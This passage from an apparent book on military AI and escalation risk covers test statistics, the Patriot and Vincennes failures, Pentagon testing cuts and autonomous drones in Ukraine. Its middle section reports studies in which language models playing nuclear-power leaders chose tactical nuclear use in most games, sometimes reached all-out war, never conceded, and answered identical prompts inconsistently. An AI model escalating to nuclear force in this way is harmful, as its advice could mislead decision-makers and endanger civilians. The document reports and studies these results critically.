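### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the destroyer's software has learned to recognise attacking aircraft from thousands of examples. Its developers usually can't divide what it has learned into independent parts and multiply their failure rates, as engineers could with the bomb, so they have to rely mainly on trials.

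Let *p* be the chance that the software fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When no failures have occurred, statisticians usually set the upper bound on *p* at the value that would give that result only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

Twenty trials without a failure leave an upper bound of about 14% on the failure rate. The software may be far more reliable, but 20 trials are too few to show it. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the Navy would need about three million trials without a failure, which would take nearly six years at one a minute. If one trial failed, it would need about 4.7 million in total. The same rule applies to nuclear weapons. Rowan notes in *A Perfect Record* that none has detonated by accident,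 but even a clean record for 70,000 warheads, roughly the number the United States has built, would leave an upper bound of about 1 in 23,000. The much lower official figure depends on the engineering argument.

The Navy may not need an error rate of one in a million for a ship's gun. Suppose its ships meet 1,000 ambiguous aircraft a year and it will accept one wrongful automatic shot in ten years. That is one error in 10,000 encounters, which would take about 30,000 trials without an error to demonstrate. A simulator could run that many in a weekend, but the result would apply only to the simulated strait. If the developers made the 30,000 trials by slightly altering 200 recorded flights, they would have much less evidence than 30,000 independent trials would provide, because a mistake about one flight would probably recur in all its variations. Whenever the developers retrain the software,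 the Navy has to ask whether the old trials still count.

Proving a low error rate takes as many trials for people as for software, and no navy has shown that its captains err less than once in 10,000 encounters. Lowther has a point when he complains that people hold AI to a standard no human meets. A fairer test would put the software and ordinary crews through the same trials. If the crews chose wrongly 2% of the time and the software made no mistakes in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the software's error rate would be 0.3%, and the Navy would have good evidence that the software did better in those conditions.

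A navy might reasonably require the software to be more reliable than a human captain, because fifty ships running the same program could all make the same mistake at once, which fifty captains are unlikely to do.

### An opponent who chooses the conditions

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble the conditions in which the Navy will use the software, but an opponent has every reason to make those conditions different.

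Suppose the software mislabels one harmless aircraft in 10,000 during tests. The coastal state then discovers that a cheap reflector on a civilian drone makes the software label the drone an attacker 90% of the time. If 1% of the aircraft near the destroyer carry the reflector, the overall error rate rises to about 0.9%, roughly 90 times the rate in the tests. The coastal state can also keep the reflectors in a warehouse until a crisis, so the captain sees years of accurate labels on patrol and has no hint of the problem.

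More random trials would not help much, since they might never include the reflector. The Navy would do better to give a hostile team the software and several months to break it. If the team found a weakness, the Navy could fix it or keep the software away from places where an enemy could exploit it. If the team found nothing, that would be reassuring, but nobody could convert it into a failure rate, because the result would depend on the team's skill and the coastal state might employ better people.

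Officers can therefore learn a good deal from testing about when to distrust a learned system, even though testing can't certify one to the standard of a nuclear weapon. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that people can exercise proper judgment over a military AI system only if they understand its operating boundaries. He says this understanding takes rigorous testing as well as training.

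### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Those boundaries are especially hard to find for a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and answers in words. A radar classifier deals with a limited range of signals, but a staff officer could ask a language model about almost any crisis. Two studies from 2026 indicate how much a model's answers depend on the test.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models in a game assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action before seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and the options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally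 replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
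| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games, but this does not mean they used the weapons. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when simulated accidents escalated its choices of a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

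The most useful result for a tester is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A navy that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it was cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the scenarios' other features. The sample is also small. Claude never reached all-out war, but it played only 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against its own copy. Even if those were independent trials, the upper bound on its rate of all-out war would be about 19%.

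Every game produced a winner, so a player about to lose had little reason to make the kind of concession that might save a real country. The models also played against each other, with no officers or ministers to question their advice. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a real government would use nuclear weapons after consulting such a model.

In August, a team from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country making the decision and some of the wording. They gave every version five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, collecting about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between not escalating, threatening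 or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of these responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, and the combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The combined rate also varied by country, averaging 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies and some of the difference may be appropriate.

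The models also often answered the same prompt differently from one run to the next. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An armed force could turn down the setting that causes part of this variation, but that would only make the answers more repeatable. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended nuclear use most often.

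Jensen and colleagues had no expert answers to compare with the models', so the benchmark can't show whether the models are worse than a human staff. The models answered single multiple-choice questions in English and could not ask for more information or call an ally. The researchers say their findings apply only to the model versions they tested.

The models used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games but almost never in the benchmark. Repetition explains part of the difference. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of games of that length. That is still far below the 64% in Payne's games, so the rest of the difference probably comes from the different models, the competition with an opponent and the deadlines. An officer who saw only one of these tests could badly misjudge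 how such a model would behave in the other.

### The office that checks the tests

Weapons can perform differently outside the laboratory, and armed forces check for this mainly through operational testing. A developer may test the destroyer's software with clean targets and its best engineers at the console. In an operational test, ordinary sailors, perhaps tired, use it in realistic conditions, such as at night among fishing boats.

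The American military services run such tests, but they also want their new weapons to succeed. In 1983 Congress created an independent Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, after several embarrassing failures. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* cites the Sergeant York air defence gun and deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle. The office sets testing policy and oversees the trials of major weapons. It cannot veto a weapon by itself, so its influence depends largely on having experts who notice a weak test and senior people who can make the services listen.

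In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Accounts of the office's original size differ. The Office of Senator Warren (2026), citing congressional auditors, says that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw also fell, for several reasons, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. On GAO's figures, the office went from about three programmes per civilian post to nearly six, and then to just under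 four.

The averages do not show the loss of knowledge. Staff told the GAO that they had to take on more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach the troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". That is a serious problem for the destroyer's captain. If his software often misreads small aircraft at sunset and nobody has recorded it, he will not know to hold fire then and will trust the label as much as at any other hour.

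Staff also feared that the services might avoid some operational tests by using a faster route for buying weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that this route falls outside the office's formal mandate. By May 2026, the office had not sent Congress an overdue report on how the cuts had affected its work.

The evidence on the effects of the cuts comes mainly from people who worked in the office, who have an interest in its size. The services still have their own test teams, and the GAO did not identify a weapon that had failed in combat because of the cuts. But a loss of independent testing would be hard to see from outside, because fewer people would be recording failures.

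The cuts also came when the Pentagon's test policies already needed improvement. The GAO made 13 recommendations on those policies, such as involving testers in plans to buy weapons and asking users for feedback throughout development. The Pentagon fully accepted seven.

### Who has to prove what

The GAO's survey of officials on ten AI projects gives some idea of how the Pentagon handles learned systems. The department had 378 AI projects as of February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, so the survey can't show how common a problem is among the rest.

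KJZZ reports that officials on six of the ten projects said their teams had identified risks in using the system operationally. That is not necessarily bad news, because every such system has risks and a team has to find them before it can reduce them. It would be useful to know whether the other four teams had looked. It is more concerning that three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects after deployment. Trials can't cover everything an enemy might do, so somebody has to watch for changes once the system is in use.

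The small office that promotes responsible AI, which is separate from the testing office, is also short of people. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill its seven empty posts during a reorganisation. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council meant to help parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but by 22 October it had done neither.

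Skeptics of flash war assume that armed forces will refuse machines they can't rely on. This assumption is more plausible if a machine's supporters have to prove it is safe, because no practical number of trials could prove that a learned system makes a catastrophic mistake less than once in a million times. A defense department that insisted on such proof would keep such systems out of decisions to escalate for a long time.

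The same arithmetic works against skeptics if they have to prove that a machine is dangerous. Twenty trials without a failure would then look like a success, even though a machine that fails one time in ten has about a 12% chance of passing all 20. The Pentagon has put weapons into service before finishing their trials, as it did with missile defence, and its January 2026 AI strategy makes speed a priority.

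The skeptics' premise still seems sound for nuclear warheads, whose safety depends on decades of physical engineering that the 2025 cuts did not affect. It also has some force in nuclear command, where General Shanahan and others have resisted letting AI decide whether to launch. I think it is now much weaker for targeting software, planning tools and most conventional weapons. An officer may distrust the software as much as ever, but he needs a test record to show his superiors, and the Pentagon has cut the staff who would check whether that record is reliable.

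## Weapons fielded before their users understood them

Official inquiries have examined several failures of American air and missile defence in detail, so its record is a good test of whether armed forces refuse to use machines they cannot predict. Crews have repeatedly gone on duty with equipment that they or their commanders misunderstood, although on one occasion people, rather than the machine, made the mistake.

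### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. An Army battery of Patriot air defence missiles was protecting the air base there but did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

The Patriot's designers had expected it to be used against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and was used against Scuds, which fly more than twice as fast as the targets it was built for. When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next and then searches only that area, called the range gate. The computer confirms that the object is a Scud if it appears there, but filters the missile out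 if the gate is in the wrong place.

The prediction depends on the time, which the system's clock counted in whole tenths of a second. The computer had to convert that count into seconds, but binary arithmetic cannot express one tenth exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third, and the computer had only 24 bits for the number. It lost about 0.000000095 seconds every tenth of a second. There are 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, so after that time the error was:

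3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO puts the clock error at 0.3433 seconds. A Scud travelling at the speed GAO gives, 3,750 miles an hour (about 1,676 metres a second), would cover roughly 575 metres in that time. GAO's table lists the resulting shift as 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because the table shows that a shift of only 137 metres, reached after about 20 hours, was enough to lose the target, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

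The Army had known about the problem for two weeks. On 11 February the office in Alabama that maintained the software received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so after about 20 hours it would reach 50%, enough for the system to lose a Scud. According to GAO, Army officials never used the data to work this out. They assumed that other crews did not run their Patriots for even eight hours continuously.

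They released a correction on 16 February. Five days later they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. A crew that knew the limit could have protected itself by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day too late. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot missile's tragic failure might have been averted* (1991), it arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates may be right, since GAO also reports that wartime transport delayed delivery.

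American commanders had portable recorders that could have collected the same kind of data the Israelis did, but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the Patriot down without warning. They showed the military caution that skeptics describe, but as a result they went without equipment that might have exposed the weapon's fault.

The crew had authority to fire at Scuds, but the machine failed to give them a target. It failed the "always" half of the nuclear dilemma, the requirement that a weapon always work when its users order it to. Afterwards the Army corrected the software and tested whether long running times caused other faults. The error did not widen the war, which was already at its height and ended three days later.

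### Trained to trust the system

The Army came out of the Gulf War more confident in the Patriot. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes what followed in *Patriot Wars*. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with an operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, with an operator only on the loop. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system designed for nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are much more likely.

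When the Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step, so crews used it against Scuds in 1991, and doing so gradually became normal. Bode and Huelss describe this kind of drift in air defence. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but says he "got nowhere" with the people who developed the system and its training.

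In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defense batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, called this a substantial success. But American Patriot crews also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

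The board found that the Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Two of those flights were wrongly fired on, or one in 20,500. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 61,500 flights without an error to show that the true rate was lower than that. Because real targets were so rare, software that identified almost every aircraft correctly could still be a poor guide to which ones to shoot at. Two of the eleven American engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

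The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The aircraft also didn't answer the battery's electronic challenge because its identification system had failed, probably after losing power in a way the crew could not have noticed.

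The battery was poorly prepared to catch the mistake. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it had to reach headquarters by radio through another battery. It also lacked the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft. The crew was authorised to fire in self-defence and followed the rules. The inquiry found that the crew had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had practised responding to general threats more than recognising false alarms.

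If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Accounts differ on how much time the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says about a minute, and FlightGlobal reports less than a minute, with up to 50 tracks to monitor. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at under ten seconds. If the Ministry's figure is right, training may have mattered more than time pressure.

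### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This step was meant to let people check each target a second time.

Then, as Hawley tells it, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted his batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor searched for a target with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it.

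This is probably the best example of de facto delegation in the Patriot's history. The officer held the authority and gave an order, but he did not mean it as an order to fire. The precaution adopted after the first accident had also changed the effect of his order. An Army board thought he should have stopped the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

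Hawley has a stake in this account, since the accidents bore out his 1992 warning, but other evidence supports him. He reports that the Army's own investigators called the Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied. A series of operational tests had also shown that the software misclassified targets. According to Hawley, the crews' training covered little of this. The Army taught its operators to trust the system despite having evidence of its weakness.

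After the second accident, the Air Force took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. The Army added more oversight and began teaching operators to question the software's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened training substantially, and crews made similar errors in a later test of software intended to correct the problems of 2003. The accidents did not widen the war, since the aircraft and the batteries belonged to the same coalition. British and American investigators shared their evidence, which two hostile states would be unlikely to do.

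Hawley does not want to abolish automatic modes. He thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people, and that operators who distrust a system too much can also cause it to fail. He objects to using a mode built for that emergency in a sky full of friendly aircraft, with crews who do not know when to doubt it.

### The climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and helps the crew aim missiles. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the crew's testimony did not match the system's tapes.

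The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. A sailor checking the airliner's identification signal saw a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Although the sailor had selected the airliner on his screen, the area the equipment checked had to be moved by hand, and he left it set around the airport for almost 90 seconds. The main Aegis data showed only a civilian code.

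Several crew members became convinced the aircraft was an F-14. As it came closer, some reported that it was diving towards them.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the Aegis data | Altitudes that crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 and 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, at missile launch | 12,950 feet | 10,000 and 7,800 feet |

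The airliner climbed the whole time. The investigators suggested that one sailor may have called out its distance and others may have mistaken the number for its altitude. If so, a report that it had gone from 11 miles to 9 could have sounded like a dive from 11,000 feet to 9,000. They also traced one sailor's memory of 7,800 feet to the aircraft's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

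General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, reviewed the findings for the Department of Defense. He noted that the officer advising the captain on air threats accepted the reports of a descent without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the airliner climbing. Crist thought tiredness and stress might help explain the false reports. A medical team called the effect "scenario fulfillment", meaning that someone who is sure what is happening may reject data that do not fit.

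The captain, Will Rogers, was preoccupied with the gunboats and depended on what his officers told him. His large screens could not show altitude. He had authority to fire in self-defence, but he also asked his superior for permission, and got it on condition that he warn the aircraft first. The superior had no live link to the ship's data, so he could not check the report. His approval was a second human decision based on the first one's mistake, much as the regional commander's would be if he relied on the destroyer's report. Rogers waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away, by which time he had known about it for three minutes and 40 seconds.

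The Aegis sensors measured the aircraft's altitude correctly, but the crew wrongly reported that it was diving. The investigators concluded that if Rogers had relied on the Aegis data alone, he "might not have engaged". This is strong evidence that the human in the loop is not always the safe element.

An automatic Aegis might not have spared the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the system was never meant to identify an aircraft's type. Someone had to decide what its accurate measurements meant. Crowe also doubted that the altitude error was decisive, because a hostile aircraft could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. Under regional orders at the time, crews classified every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". A program that followed this rule and fired at anything that kept approaching and ignored warnings would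 also have destroyed the airliner, perhaps at 20 miles.

Other people judged the aircraft correctly. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides decided it was no threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship. Members of his crew recognised it as a commercial flight. An officer on the Vincennes also told Rogers it was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. So correct human judgment was available, but it did not determine the outcome. A warning on Rogers's screen that the spoken reports contradicted the radar might have helped more than removing the crew or trusting them.

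The Pentagon punished nobody. The investigators recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, make the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft, and train crews among civilian traffic. They advised against changing the rules of engagement, though Crist ordered a correction to the blanket label for aircraft from Iran.

Nearly ten hours after the shootdown, the Vincennes was still wrongly reporting that the aircraft had been descending at 7,800 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe's first public account also wrongly described the airliner as diving and outside its normal air corridor. If Iran had struck back that day, American leaders would have chosen their response believing that an Iranian fighter had attacked a US ship.

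Iran accused the United States of shooting the airliner down deliberately. *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Washington apologised and offered compensation to the families. The fighting did not widen, though a country less exhausted by war might have responded differently. By the time the report came out, Iran was about to begin a ceasefire in its long war with Iraq.

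### A missile shield ahead of its tests

The Patriot and Aegis problems came to light after the weapons had entered service, but the American government fielded homeland missile defence knowing that testing was incomplete. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is meant to stop a small long-range missile attack, such as one from North Korea, by hitting the warheads in space. In December 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to have a first version ready in 2004. Less than a week earlier, a test had failed because the part meant to hit the target did not separate from its rocket.

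The administration argued that North Korea might soon have a missile that could reach the United States, which had no defence against one. It said that even an unreliable interceptor would be better than nothing, and that engineers could keep testing and improving the system while it was in service. The Army placed the first interceptor in its silo in Alaska in July 2004, and the administration treated the system as available for an emergency from late that year. In the next two intercept tests, the interceptor never left its silo. An interceptor of the deployed type first hit a target in September 2006.

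Between 1999 and the end of 2023, the system hit its target in 12 of about 20 intercept tests. The tests were few, and engineers planned the conditions in advance. If each interceptor has a 60% chance of hitting a warhead and their failures are unrelated, the chance that four interceptors all miss is about 2.6%. As with Lowther and McGiffin's algorithms, a shared weakness could make that chance far higher.

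Soldiers operate the system under Northern Command, the headquarters responsible for defending the American homeland. After two misses in 2010, the Pentagon stopped accepting new interceptors while engineers looked for the fault, and a redesigned version hit its target in 2014. The system has never fired at a real attack, so it has had no chance to widen a war that way. But a president who believed it would almost certainly stop a North Korean missile might be more willing to escalate by striking North Korea first, although nobody can learn from 20 tests how the system would perform in that war.

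### Why defenders accept poor machines

Commanders put up with these systems because the alternative looked worse. A crew that turned off the Patriot in 2003 would have faced Iraqi ballistic missiles without it, and a president who waited for complete tests in 2004 would have had no homeland missile defence. A defensive machine only has to be better than none. Skeptics are therefore wrong that armed forces generally refuse machines they poorly understand, but they can argue that this tolerance should not extend to escalation. The regional commander considering whether to bomb the coastal base usually has other choices, such as moving his ships, and a faulty machine is harder to justify when he can wait.

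These governments also gave the machines narrow permissions, none of which included the authority to widen a war. In automatic mode, a Patriot could fire at something in the air that its software classified as a threat, but it could not open a second front, choose a city to attack or order a bomber to take off. Even the accidental order to fire at the F/A-18 came from a person, and the interceptor pursued a single track.

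Critics can reply that such a narrow shot may be enough to start a war. In 1991 and 2003 the United States was already fighting Iraq at full scale, and the aircraft the Patriots hit belonged to its own side. In a third accident in 2003, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Forces from the same coalition could sort out such mistakes through their shared command. In a disputed strait, a navy fired on by a rival would have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether the first shot was an error.

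## Does urgency override caution?

Officials thought waiting was the greater danger, so they put homeland missile defence into service before engineers had finished testing it. The Pentagon has standing procedures for making that choice, and Russia and Ukraine have been making it during their war.

### How the fast routes save time

In an ordinary American weapons programme, the armed forces first agree what the weapon must do. The developer then builds and tests it, and for major programmes the law requires operational testing before full production. The whole process often takes about a decade. Rapid prototyping is meant to put a working prototype in the field within five years. The urgent-need route is meant to deliver in under two years when troops may die or a mission may fail without new equipment.

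The table is based on the Pentagon's December 2019 instructions for the two faster routes. The Pentagon has been rewriting its buying rules since 2025, so some details may have changed.

| Stage | Ordinary major programme | Rapid prototyping | Urgent need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests | Full series | Shortened to suit a prototype | Reduced to what the urgent mission needs |
| Before troops receive it | Operational tests on early production models | Demonstration in a realistic setting | Brief assessment, after which known faults may remain |
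| Full operational test | Before full production | Often postponed until the service decides to buy in quantity | Largely replaced by use on the battlefield |
| Later decision | Further tests and upgrades | Drop it, produce it or start an ordinary programme | Within about a year of entering service, drop it, keep it or start an ordinary programme |

Suppose the destroyer's squadron asks for a new gun to shoot down small drones. In an ordinary programme, sailors would try it at night among fishing boats before the Navy bought it in bulk. On the urgent route, they might fire it for a few weeks at a range and then take it to the strait, where they would use it among fishing boats for the first time. The official in charge may accept known faults, including safety faults, if he thinks going without the gun is worse.

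Armed forces can buy weapons faster without testing them less. Holland & Knight's *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes reforms that speed up decisions about what to buy, put programmes under more central management and plan for maintenance earlier. If the Navy agrees two years sooner on what the gun must do, it loses no test evidence. Testing is at risk when officials have already saved what time they can in these ways and it is the largest block of time left to cut.

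### When waiting costs lives

The case for the fast routes is that people also die during delays. Suppose drones kill ten sailors a month, and the new gun would prevent eight of those deaths. Six more months of testing would then lead to 48 more deaths. Suppose also that the gun has a 30% chance of a serious hidden fault, and that the extra tests would find and fix half of such faults. Testing would then cut the chance of sending out a faulty gun by 15 percentage points. If a fault would kill *H* people on average, testing would save an average of 0.15*H* lives, so it is worth the delay only if *H* is greater than 320.

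If the worst likely result is that the gun shoots down a friendly helicopter with 12 people aboard, the Navy should send it now. But if the fault also has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills 100,000 people, that adds about 1,000 deaths on average, and the Navy should finish the tests.

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a commander can be right to rush a weapon into a war but wrong to rush it into a tense peace. A fleet already fighting at full scale has little room to escalate further, while a destroyer in a disputed strait has a lot. The danger is that the Navy will approve the gun for the fleet and later send it to the strait without redoing the calculation.

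Ukraine's case for speed rests on a shortage of people. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) quotes Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a Ukrainian unit of ground robots, as saying that his country will never outnumber Russia and has to find its advantage in technology. He wanted to replace a third of the infantry with drones and robots in 2026. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that machines had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, and he counted each one as a life saved. His count of lives saved must be far too high, since most soldiers sent on a supply run would have come back. But even if only one mission in a hundred saved a life, that would be more than 220 lives in three months, which is a strong reason not to wait for a perfect robot.

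Most of these robots have human pilots, so this argument supports using machines in general. The argument for machines that choose their own targets depends more on jamming.

### What jamming rewards

A pilot steers an attack drone by watching its camera feed over a radio link, which Russian jammers try to cut. Many Ukrainian drones now have "target lock", according to UNIAN's *Украинские БПЛА научились поражать цель, даже когда РФ глушит связь с оператором*, a Russian-language summary of Business Insider reporting. The pilot picks and marks a target, and the software can then follow it and finish the attack if the link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says target lock also helps when a steep dive makes a drone lose its satellite connection.

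If jamming cuts the link to six drones out of ten just before they hit, a unit without target lock may lose all six attacks, while a unit with it may lose one or two. The advantage is obvious to any commander, and a person still chooses every target.

Jamming farther from the target creates pressure to give drones more autonomy. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and a tank that the pilot marked 18 seconds ago will probably still be there. If the link fails 20 kilometres out, the drone arrives 12 minutes later and the tank may have left. The commander can accept the loss of the drone or let it look for another tank by itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

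Zhluktenko says the systems now on the battlefield still have a human in the loop. Two cases made public in 2026 suggest that both armies have at least experimented with leaving the human out.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

A report on 10 June 2026 claimed that, in a test near the eastern town of Chasiv Yar, ten Ukrainian drones had cut their communications, used onboard software to search for targets, and killed Russian soldiers without a human deciding to attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the test reportedly took place two years earlier, around the middle of 2024.

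The claim comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who develops drones and has a commercial interest in how capable they seem. Kyiv has not confirmed it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentions autonomous killings by Ukrainian quadcopters in 2024 but gives no separate evidence for them. A developer could know about such a test, and the technology makes it plausible. Without video, software logs or a second witness, outsiders cannot verify his account.

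According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine says it fields no system that selects and attacks targets by itself, and it prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. Yet UNIAN reports that the defence ministry has praised a Ukrainian drone, the LITAVR, whose guidance system identifies its target and steers to it automatically. Either the prohibition is narrower than it sounds or Ukraine no longer follows it in practice.

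### The evidence from Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is much better for the Russian strike of 6 July on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because it left wreckage. The *New York Times* investigation drew on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), lists what they found in the drones that attacked the city.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | What it supports |
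|---|---|---|
| Cameras, but no antennas for an operator | Ukrainian examination of wreckage | No pilot steered by radio |
| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | Ukrainian air defence officials | No pilot steered by radio |
| Nvidia minicomputers | Reporters photographed them in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model | The drones could analyse images on board |
| Stored pictures of terrain | Ukrainian experts who read the unencrypted computer | The drone could find its way without a pilot |
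| Code naming kinds of object to attack | The same experts | The drone could choose its own aim point |
| Propane tanks as the intended target | Inference by experts and officials | Probable, but the drone never reached them |

Most of this would also fit a weapon that chooses nothing. A cruise missile can fly without a pilot, give off no radio signal and compare the ground below with stored pictures, all on its way to a point somebody picked the day before. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*. But the same module could run a simple target lock. The code determines whether a drone picks an object or flies to a spot on a map, and the public has only the Ukrainian experts' description of it.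 The *Times* article also doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

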